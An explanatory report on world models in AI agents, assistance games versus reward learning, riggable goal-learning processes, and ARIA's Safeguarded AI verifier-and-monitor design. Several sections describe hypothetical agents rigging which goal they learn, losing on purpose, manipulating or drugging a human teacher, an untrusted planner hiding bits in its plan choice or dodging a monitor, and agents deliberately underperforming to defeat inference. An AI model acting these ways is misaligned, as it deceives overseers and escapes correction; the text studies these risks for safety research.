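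In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), yet Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but was less accurate than several models with much higher rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon's accuracy at 58%, ten points above Argon's. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore got about 48 right and 2 wrong, and left the other 50 unanswered or only partly answered.

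Results from an earlier version of the test, with different questions, allow a fuller comparison. The counts below follow from the accuracy and guessing rates in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and in a September announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026):

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |
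| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |

GPT-6 Astra gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol but only four more right ones. Most of the improvement came from Astra declining to answer more often. Astra and Argon had almost the same net score (43 and 42), although Astra answered many more questions.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because it counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses on 40 questions with a 30% chance on each will get, on average, 12 more right than an equally knowledgeable model that declines them all. To guess rarely and still have respectable accuracy, a model has to be able to tell which of its answers are reliable. A model that guesses often may also have this ability but answer anyway. The figures also can't show how much RL contributed, because they compare finished models from different developers.

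### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

The evidence so far concerns facts that a model can put into words. Other researchers have studied what an agent must have learned about its environment to act well. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently competent agent can recover an approximate model of its environment from the agent's choices.

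Their environment has a finite list of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. It must achieve every goal of this kind with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. The model recovered from its choices, $\hat{P}$, then satisfies

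$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the agent might have to try a door 100 times, where each try has an 80% chance of opening it. Its first action commits it to the goal that the door opens at most $k$ times or the goal that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent should choose "more" when $k = 70$ and "at most" when $k = 90$. Its choice switches near $k = 80$, so we can infer the probability of 0.8 even though the agent never states it.

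For this door, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.06. The error is at most 0.018 even for an agent that achieves its goals with only a tenth of the best possible probability, provided it can handle sequences of 10,001 subgoals. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals.

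The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose an action causes an accident one time in a thousand. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee only limits the error to 0.0047, nearly five times the accident's probability. The agent can meet the standard of competence while treating the accident as impossible. This matters a great deal if an overseer wants to use the recovered model to foresee accidents.

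Agents that optimize only for the immediate result are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be learned from it. MuZero's model, which is trained to serve its planner, is also narrower than one might expect from the theorem, because the theorem applies to agents competent at many goals and MuZero has only one goal per game.

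The theorem does not cover environments that the agent sees only in part, which include nearly all those a language model deals with. It also assumes that the agent is competent at the goals used as queries, so it guarantees nothing about an agent that deliberately does badly on some of them.

The theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't show how the agent works inside. A table listing the best action for every history and every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and the door method would recover the probability of 0.8 from it. But no entry or group of entries would be the world model, and nobody could remove the goals and keep the knowledge. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

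### Is the world model a separate part?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the stronger claim that trained networks will contain a distinct world model that people can learn to read. If so, the two stages of training might matter less than they seem to, because an overseer could find and consult the knowledge inside the finished network.

The best argument for a distinct model is that many tasks can reuse it. If a network answers questions about a city, plans routes through it and writes stories set in it, storing the street plan three times would be wasteful, and a new bridge would require three corrections. Pretraining covers a very wide range of topics and purposes, so the pressure to store facts once and use them everywhere should be strong.

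Critics reply that mixing goals and knowledge can be more efficient. A network with limited capacity and a narrow task can store conclusions instead of facts, and the usual training losses don't reward keeping goals and knowledge apart. Since both arguments appeal to efficiency, which one holds should depend on how varied the goals are and how limited the capacity is. Ruthenis's argument is strongest for a general-purpose model fresh from pretraining, and a long period of RL on a few kinds of task should weaken it.

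Interpretability research provides better evidence that a model's knowledge is readable than that it is distinct from its planner. Richens and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that recovered the state of a game board from a network's internal activity. Researchers also alter this internal record and check that the network's moves change as if the board had changed, which is good evidence that the network uses the record. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's internal states carried factual information that its answers did not reveal.

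These methods have two limitations. Researchers usually train the probe on labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the model of the world lies in the network, the probe or both. Finding a record of the present board also does not show that the network can predict the result of each move. Richens and colleagues mention some evidence of planning inside networks not designed to plan, but a network can plan without keeping its model of the world separate from its goals.

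If RL added a small goal-seeking part to the predictor and left the rest untouched, one might expect it to change few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL does change few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own models to the number format, which stored weights with so few digits that many small changes rounded to nothing. When they repeated the training with more digits, performance was identical and the changes were no longer confined to a few weights. The changes also had full rank, which means that no small set of directions could describe them.

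This counts against the simplest picture of an added part, but it doesn't show that RL mixed goals into the knowledge, since a change can alter every weight and still leave most facts intact. Shenfeld and colleagues found that large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting. The recall experiments also support this, because RL changed which facts the models gave as answers far more than which facts they could produce at all. Knowledge and its use can vary somewhat independently even when they share all their weights. To show that they are separate parts, researchers would have to take the knowledge out of one trained network, attach it to a planner with a different goal, and find that the knowledge still produced accurate predictions.

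## Systems that learn what people want while acting

In the systems described so far, someone supplied the goal as a cost function, a game score or a photograph. People often cannot say exactly what they want a machine to do, so some systems have to learn the goal as well. If such a system acts while it is learning, its actions can influence what it learns about its goal.

There are two main ways to build a system that learns what people want. In *reward learning*, one module infers the goal and passes its conclusion to another module, which acts on it. In an *assistance game*, a single policy learns the goal and acts while still uncertain about it, so asking a question is one of the actions it can plan. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for combining learning and acting in one policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike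 et al., 2020) describes what can go wrong when a system learns a goal and pursues it at the same time.

### The goal as a hidden part of the state

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game for a human and a robot. A random draw sets the initial state of the world and a fixed parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$.

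This makes the goal one more hidden fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of policies needs only the state of the world and the robot's belief about $\theta$, much as a planner in a POMDP needs only its belief. But the robot cannot interpret the human's actions without knowing how the human chooses them, a problem Witsenhausen's second controller also had.

In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected this would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the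 human instead makes one of each, the human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

The human should switch from making two staples to making one of each when both choices give the same total value, at $92(1-\theta) = 51$, or $\theta \approx 0.45$. In the best solution, making one of each therefore means that $\theta$ is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, the same choice would mean that $\theta$ is between 0.34 and 0.66, so the robot's beliefs about the goal should depend partly on its own abilities.

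### A pie for Alice

A reward learner finishes inferring the goal before it starts to act, and Shah thinks this order is a mistake. In an interview with TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It should make the crust first, then ask Alice which filling to add when she gets home.

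Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another half-hour, and Alice will be home in an hour. She is equally likely to want any of the three pies. The right one is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each half-hour she waits at home subtracts 1 from the total.

| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Alice's wait | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and start now | 1/3 | 30 minutes | 2.3 |
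| Ask, then start | 1 | 90 minutes | 7 |
| Make the crust, ask, add the filling | 1 | 30 minutes | 9 |

The best plan relies on an answer that the robot does not have yet but expects to get. A dual controller makes a similar calculation when it chooses an input partly for what the output will reveal. A reward learner cannot form this plan because its acting module has no action for asking. Shah adds that alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't help if they still do not communicate. The acting module would plan as though no answer were coming, so it might finish the crust and add whichever filling seemed most likely.

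Shah and colleagues also showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all the communication happens before any of the acting. An optimal player of an assistance game without this restriction can therefore do at least as well as a reward learner.

A merged system can also work out which questions are worth asking. A household robot designed only to learn $\theta$ might ask Alice when she eats dinner and what colour she would paint her house. Both answers reveal something about her preferences, but only the one about dinner is likely to affect what the robot does. To skip the question about paint, the robot has to predict its own future plans.

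Designers can get this benefit without fully merging the modules. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that keeps a separate reward model but chooses the questions that help most in finding a good policy, rather than making the model equally accurate everywhere. The method significantly outperformed earlier ones in simulated driving and control tasks. Its drawback, similar to MuZero's, is that the model may be poor wherever accuracy would not have helped this planner. A new robot that could paint houses would have to ask Alice more questions.

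Shah's third benefit is that an assistant can learn from what people do while helping them. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl at once. A reward learner would have to watch her bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

The main difficulty is computation. An optimal assistant keeps a probability for every goal Alice might have and updates all of them whenever she acts, which is intractable when there are many possible goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters and unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons. The paper's own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

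Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), studied an assistant that works with the same person repeatedly and observes only that person's actions. They found efficient learning algorithms for both the assistant and the person. In the long run, the pair earns on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. Their bound on the loss grows with the number of times the joint policy changes, presumably because each change can alter what the person's actions mean.

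### Asking the parent with the easier answer

Planning to learn becomes dangerous when a system can choose what it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that, like a child seeking career advice, asks a parent what to be and adopts the answer as its goal. Suppose the agent knows that its mother always says "banker" and its father always says "doctor". Rewards are easier to earn as a banker, so the agent would get 10 with that goal and 1 with the goal of being a doctor. If it maximises the reward it will end up with, it asks its mother and treats her answer as knowledge of what it should want. But it already knew both answers, so it learned nothing by asking and picked its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

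The agent will even give up reward to do this. Suppose that asking the mother reduces its reward by 1, whichever goal it ends up with. Asking her is now worth 9, which is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. So the agent asks her, even though this is certain to be worse under both goals. By the banker's standard, asking her is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10, while by the doctor's standard the values are 0 and 1.

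A learning process like this is *riggable*, which means that the agent's policy can shift the reward function it expects to learn. For each complete history $h$ of actions and observations, let $e(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on, weighted by their probabilities. The process is riggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

depends on the policy $\pi$, either at the start or from some later point on. Here the sum is the banker's reward function if the agent asks the mother and the doctor's if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every goal. For any riggable process, they showed that some substitution of other reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

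Some riggable processes look like careful inquiry. The post *learning and manipulating learning*, which explains the paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can question two guards, one of whom always tells the truth while the other lies. Once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. Its best policy is to stop asking questions, because more evidence would commit it to cake.

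### Learning without steering

The stricter condition is that a process should be *uninfluenceable*. The right goal must be a fact about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not change. Let $\mu$ stand for a possible world, and let $P(R \mid \mu)$ be the probability that $R$ is the right reward function in that world. After a history $h$, the agent's belief about its goal must be

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

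Here $P(\mu \mid h)$ is the ordinary Bayesian belief about the world, and the designers choose $P(R \mid \mu)$ in advance. The formula has no term for how much reward each goal would bring, just as Bayes' rule for a POMDP has no reward term. The agent's process meets the condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The assistance game also meets it, because $\theta$ has its value before anyone acts.

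Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The agent has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so it cannot shift the average. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on whom the agent asks, so no fact about that world determines it.

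An agent can exploit this gap. Armstrong and colleagues imagine one about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. Normally it earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards for white and black, so that it earns a reward if its opponent wins. It has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

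The uninfluenceable condition resembles the absence of a dual effect, since both restrict how actions can affect later knowledge. A coin example adapted from *learning and manipulating learning* shows how they differ. The agent's goal depends on which side of a hidden coin is up, and $p$ is the probability the agent assigns to heads.

| Action | $p$ afterwards | Average of $p$ | Remaining variance |
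|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the coin alone | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| Look at it | 0 or 1, equally likely | ½ | 0 |
| Set it to heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a dual effect, every action would leave the same variance, so the agent could not choose to learn by looking at the coin. The uninfluenceable condition allows looking, because looking does not change the average of $p$, but forbids setting the coin. Rewarding the agent for being certain of its goal would give it no reason to prefer looking to setting, because it is equally certain after either.

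### What it costs to remove the incentive

The crudest remedy is a fixed prior. If the agent gives each career a weight of one half and keeps those weights whatever anyone says, it gains nothing by choosing the mother, but it also can't learn which goal is right. Suppose that a pile of money is worth 10 if the banker's goal is right and nothing otherwise, while a stethoscope is worth 1 if the doctor's goal is right and nothing otherwise. With fixed weights, the money is worth 5 on average and the stethoscope 0.5, so the agent always takes the money. An agent that could ask an honest parent would average 5.5. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from the cases in which the doctor's goal is right, where the agent with fixed weights gets nothing.

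In another remedy, the designers choose a default policy, calculate the average goal it would lead to, and adjust what the agent learns from every other action so that the average stays the same. If the mother always says "banker", the father always says "doctor", and the default is to toss a coin to decide which one to ask, the agent ends up with an equal mix of the two goals whichever parent it asks.

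An agent can still learn something when the answers are uncertain, but the adjustment can distort what it learns. In an example equivalent to one from Armstrong and colleagues, the default is to ask a parent who always says "banker", while the other parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". If the agent asks the other parent, its average goal across the two answers must still be the banker's goal. If that parent says "doctor", the agent's goal becomes half the banker's goal plus half the doctor's. If that parent says "banker", it becomes one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's. In the second case, the agent would gain by making things worse by the doctor's standard, which neither parent asked for.

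A third remedy uses a counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. The designers can instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

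Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. Money is one square north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent weights the goals equally until it gets an answer, then adopts the first one it gets. The counterfactual agent adopts whatever the mother would say if asked, which the researchers also used as the correct goal.

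| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
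| They agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent refuses to learn, because asking would replace the half weight it gives the banker's goal with the doctor's goal. When the mother would say "banker", the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

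The counterfactual agent depends heavily on its world model, which has to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never arise. Nobody can check such predictions directly. The designers also have to choose the default and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Perhaps the most serious drawback is that designers who want a guarantee against rigging give up the chance to correct the learning process later, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

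### When people's answers can be influenced

The arguments for and against merging are more compatible than they look. Shah wants the planner to anticipate what it will learn, while Armstrong and colleagues object to a planner that can choose its own goal. An assistance game lets the planner anticipate answers without choosing the goal, but only if the system correctly models where people's answers come from, which is a demanding condition. A comment in *why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that the AI can influence what a human says, so what the human says is not a variable that the AI discovers in the world.

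Suppose the agent can ask an honest question, which always gets a true answer, or a leading question, which always gets the answer "banker". The two careers are equally likely to be right, and the money and the stethoscope have the same values as before. If the agent takes every answer at face value, it expects 10 from the leading question and 5.5 from the honest one, so it asks the leading question. If it applies Bayes' rule with a correct model of how people answer, it learns nothing from the leading question and expects only 5 from it, so it asks the honest one. In this example, the agent prefers to rig the answer only when its rule for interpreting answers leaves out an influence that its planner accounts for.

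*AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true hidden reward instead of human feedback. This follows from the mathematics of the game, but an assistant working with real people has to infer the true reward from their behaviour, and its model of that behaviour may be wrong.

A critical reply to *learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose goal is always to maximise how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this goal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The reply calls the mathematical approach "most likely a dead end" unless researchers add constraints, perhaps by separating the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. That seems too harsh, since uninfluenceability still helps prevent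 an agent from choosing its own goal. But as the example shows, it does not prevent an agent from manipulating people to achieve a goal it already has.

Assistance games also assume that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) dropped this assumption and simulated people who were still learning which options they liked by trying them. Assistance improved the results for most of these learners, but an assistant that ignored their learning could leave them worse off than no assistance.

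Those simulated people could still discover a fixed fact about how good each option was for them. If the help people receive partly shapes what they want, there may be no fixed goal for an uninfluenceable process to reveal. The assistants in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) don't estimate the goal at all. They try to give people more influence over what happens, so there is no estimate for their actions to shift.

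## Safeguarded AI and its verified world model

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of designs meant to keep a system within limits even if its goal is wrong, whereas an assistance game is meant to make a system safe by having it learn the right goal. People write or audit a world model and decide which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI planner can then act only if its plan comes with a proof that, according to the model, the plan avoids those outcomes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has developed this idea since 2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

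### Model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds two components to a world model. The *safety specification* defines which effects of the system's actions are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that a plan meets the specification within the model. The model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

In a POMDP, a state and an action lead to one probability distribution over what happens next. Here, they lead to a set of distributions:

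$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

where $\Delta(O \times S)$ stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and state, and $\mathcal{P}$ for sets of them. The set represents uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. For example, the model might allow a human driver to brake or to swerve without assigning a probability to either. The verifier must then show that the plan is acceptable in both cases.

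The planner can be a large neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks the plan and its proof. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

### From a model to a certificate

Supply chains are one of the programme's intended uses. For example, suppose a hospital uses one crate of a drug every week, and an AI plans its orders.

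The model's state is the number of crates in stock. Each week's delivery fails with a probability of at most 20%, whatever happened in earlier weeks. The model doesn't give the exact probability, which may change from week to week.

The specification is that the probability of running out within a year must be at most one in a million.

The AI proposes starting with ten crates and ordering two every week. The stock rises by one crate each week the delivery arrives and falls by one each week it does not.

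With the plan, the AI submits a *certificate*, the function $V(x) = 4^{-x}$, where $x$ is the number of crates. The verifier checks that $V$ is 1 when the stock is zero and that it starts at $4^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. It also checks that $V$ never rises on average. If the delivery fails with probability $q$, the expected value of $V$ a week later is

$$q\,4^{-(x-1)} + (1-q)\,4^{-(x+1)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{15}{4}\,q\right)4^{-x},$$

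which is no more than $4^{-x}$ whenever $q$ is at most 0.2.

If we follow the stock until it runs out or the year ends, the average final value of $V$ cannot exceed its starting value, $4^{-10}$. The final value is 1 in every run where the stock reaches zero, and it is never negative. The probability of running out is therefore at most $4^{-10}$, just under one in a million, and the verifier approves the plan. If the AI had proposed starting with nine crates, the same function would have given a bound of about four in a million, and the verifier would have rejected the plan.

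Mathematicians call a function like $V$ a *supermartingale*. One of the 22 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* works on such certificates. The check does not depend on how the AI found $V$, so the AI could have used any method, including guesswork.

### What the design separates

The model is complete before the planner proposes anything, and the planner cannot edit it. MuZero's training changes its model to suit its planner, but here the planner's success has no effect on the model. A planner designed to save storage space and one designed to avoid waste must both satisfy the same rules about deliveries.

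Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right level of detail for the model depends on the safety specification and on how people will use the system. The hospital's model does not include temperature, so if someone later requires the drug to stay cold, its developers will have to add temperature to the model.

The planner also keeps some influence by choosing among the plans that pass. If 1,024 plans pass, its choice can carry ten bits of hidden information. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the planner should also have to prove that its solution is the only correct one. It could then only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the hospital, this would require a rule that picks out a single plan, such as the cheapest one that passes.

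### A proof inside a model that may be wrong

Suppose that all the deliveries come from one factory, and a fault there could stop them for ten weeks. A hospital with ten crates would run out. The model leaves this out, because it assumes that each delivery has at least an 80% chance of arriving whatever happened before. If the chance of such a fault during the year is 1%, then

$$P(\text{running out}) \le 0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 1\%.$$

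A proof with a bound of one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1%, while halving the chance of an omitted fault would halve the total. The true risk may be lower, since an omitted mechanism doesn't always cause harm. But people can't use the proof to calculate how much lower, or to get the 1% itself. They have to estimate the chance that they have missed something important, with little evidence to guide them.

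Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional and quantify it. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps has at least a $(1-\epsilon)^n$ probability of meeting it in reality. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand per week, this lower bound is 94.9% for a year-long plan and 99.6% for a four-week plan. Shorter plans therefore have stronger guarantees, but a hospital that approves thirteen four-week plans in a row faces the same total chance of error as with one year-long plan, unless it notices the error between plans.

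Failures of this type have already happened. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The proof also depends on the numbers in the model. If deliveries fail 25% of the time instead of 20%, the bound for the same plan rises to 17 in a million. A plan with a proof in one model may, like Doyle's regulators, have almost no margin for error. A more cautious model adds margin but requires a larger starting stock. This kind of proof requires 13 crates to allow for failure rates up to 25%, and 20 crates to allow for rates up to a third. If the model allowed for every delivery failing, the hospital would have to start with 53 crates, and the planner would have no decisions left to make.

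### Plans determine which parts of the model matter

Suppose the model covers 200 suppliers and wrongly makes two of them look cheap and reliable. Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner that minimises cost will choose one of those two every time, whereas a random choice would land on one of them 1% of the time. The proof doesn't prevent this, because it holds within the model, and the error is in the model itself.

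The 1% in the earlier calculation therefore depends on the planner's goal and the plans it considers, and is not a fixed property of the model. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting the planner to a few suppliers that people have investigated thoroughly, though this also rules out good plans that nobody had thought of.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that an error in a reused model can spread to every certification based on it. It recommends that whoever deploys a system first establish that the model is valid for the intended use.

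### Who writes the model

Engineers can write a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore describe several levels of ambition. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Above it are machine-generated causal models that people test against known science, then models fully audited by human experts, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. One system can mix these levels, for example by using a stricter model for its own sensors than for the people around it.

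They also rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee up to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees.

An AI could write much of the model. In her reply to critics, Ammann opposes full automation because the AI might make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. She wants narrow AI systems to help human experts, who could still audit the result. Auditors can examine every line of a model, but omissions are harder to notice. If one AI wrote both the model and the plan, it could leave out the factory fault and then propose a plan that depended on the factory.

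This division of work could still be worthwhile. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a model may be easier to audit than a planner. They leave open how often this holds outside games. In the 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The thesis adds that as AI does more of the proving, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine these most carefully.

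### Monitoring brings back information-gathering

Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. In the hospital's model, the chance that five particular deliveries in a row all fail is at most 0.03%. Five failures in a row would therefore be good reason for the monitor to reject the model and switch to a backup, such as an emergency supplier that can deliver within three weeks. If the hospital had ten crates when the factory stopped, it would still have five at that point.

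Ammann describes a design called the *black-box simplex architecture*, which includes the backup in the proof. The planner may do anything that leaves the system in a state from which the backup can recover. For the hospital, that could mean never letting the stock fall below four crates. The verifier would then have to check only a short way ahead, and a factory fault would do no harm as long as the model represented the emergency supplier correctly.

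But if the hospital never orders from that supplier, nobody will find out whether it can still deliver. The hospital could probe this by placing a small test order every month, but a planner that minimises cost has no reason to do so unless the specification requires it. An untrusted planner might also prefer plans that keep the monitor from discovering the model's errors.

The model is independent of the planner's actions only between updates. When people use the monitor's data to update the model, the planner's past choices influence what the new version contains. Each certificate applies to only one version of the model, so the verifier must check current plans again after an update.

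### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only bugs in the code. By one analysis, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not address the other 80%.

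Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. This addresses the demand for precision, but someone still has to establish that the real temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

DNA screening shows how hard this can be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that could verify whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson objects that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

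Ammann proposes a much easier test. The verifier would reject the sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. But the test assumes that harmful DNA has to get into cells by itself, and Dickson had already mentioned DNA that someone inserts directly with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The test could miss this, so a verifier that relied on it could have a valid proof and still approve a harmful sequence.

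Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, suggests in a comment on Ammann's reply that DNA machines should make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers might well be able to prove that a machine obeys such a list. The knowledge of which sequences are safe would come from the biosafety board that wrote the list, and the proof would not cover the board's judgement.

People are even harder to model than viruses. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a model used to block harmful actions must cover the social world as well as the physical one. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model include a set of possible human behaviours and require the plan to be safe for all of them. That could work for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. It would probably fail for a persuasive message, because people might respond in so many ways that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

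Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids. In a comment on the same post, a critic who attended the workshop where the framework took shape complains that advocates talk about narrow, closed domains when they defend the approach's feasibility, but about powerful AI in general when they argue for its importance. The critic also calls the approach "vaporware" and says that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

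The complaint about scope is fair. The complaint about monitoring is a good argument against the word "guaranteed", but not against the design, because the monitor deals with errors in the world model, which the proof cannot do.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend their approach more generally by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down for others to challenge. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker because it suggests only that the AI could have an accurate model. The design needs a model that people can audit, and they might be unable to read the AI's.

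Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He accepted that it would probably get better at proving theorems, but saw little sign that it would solve the harder problems of modelling and specification. ARIA later stopped funding its own proof-writing systems because AI was progressing so rapidly, which fits his prediction about theorem proving.

### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. According to The Next Web (2024), ARIA intended to demonstrate the idea in one domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, by the end of the programme. The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on the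 applications strand.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

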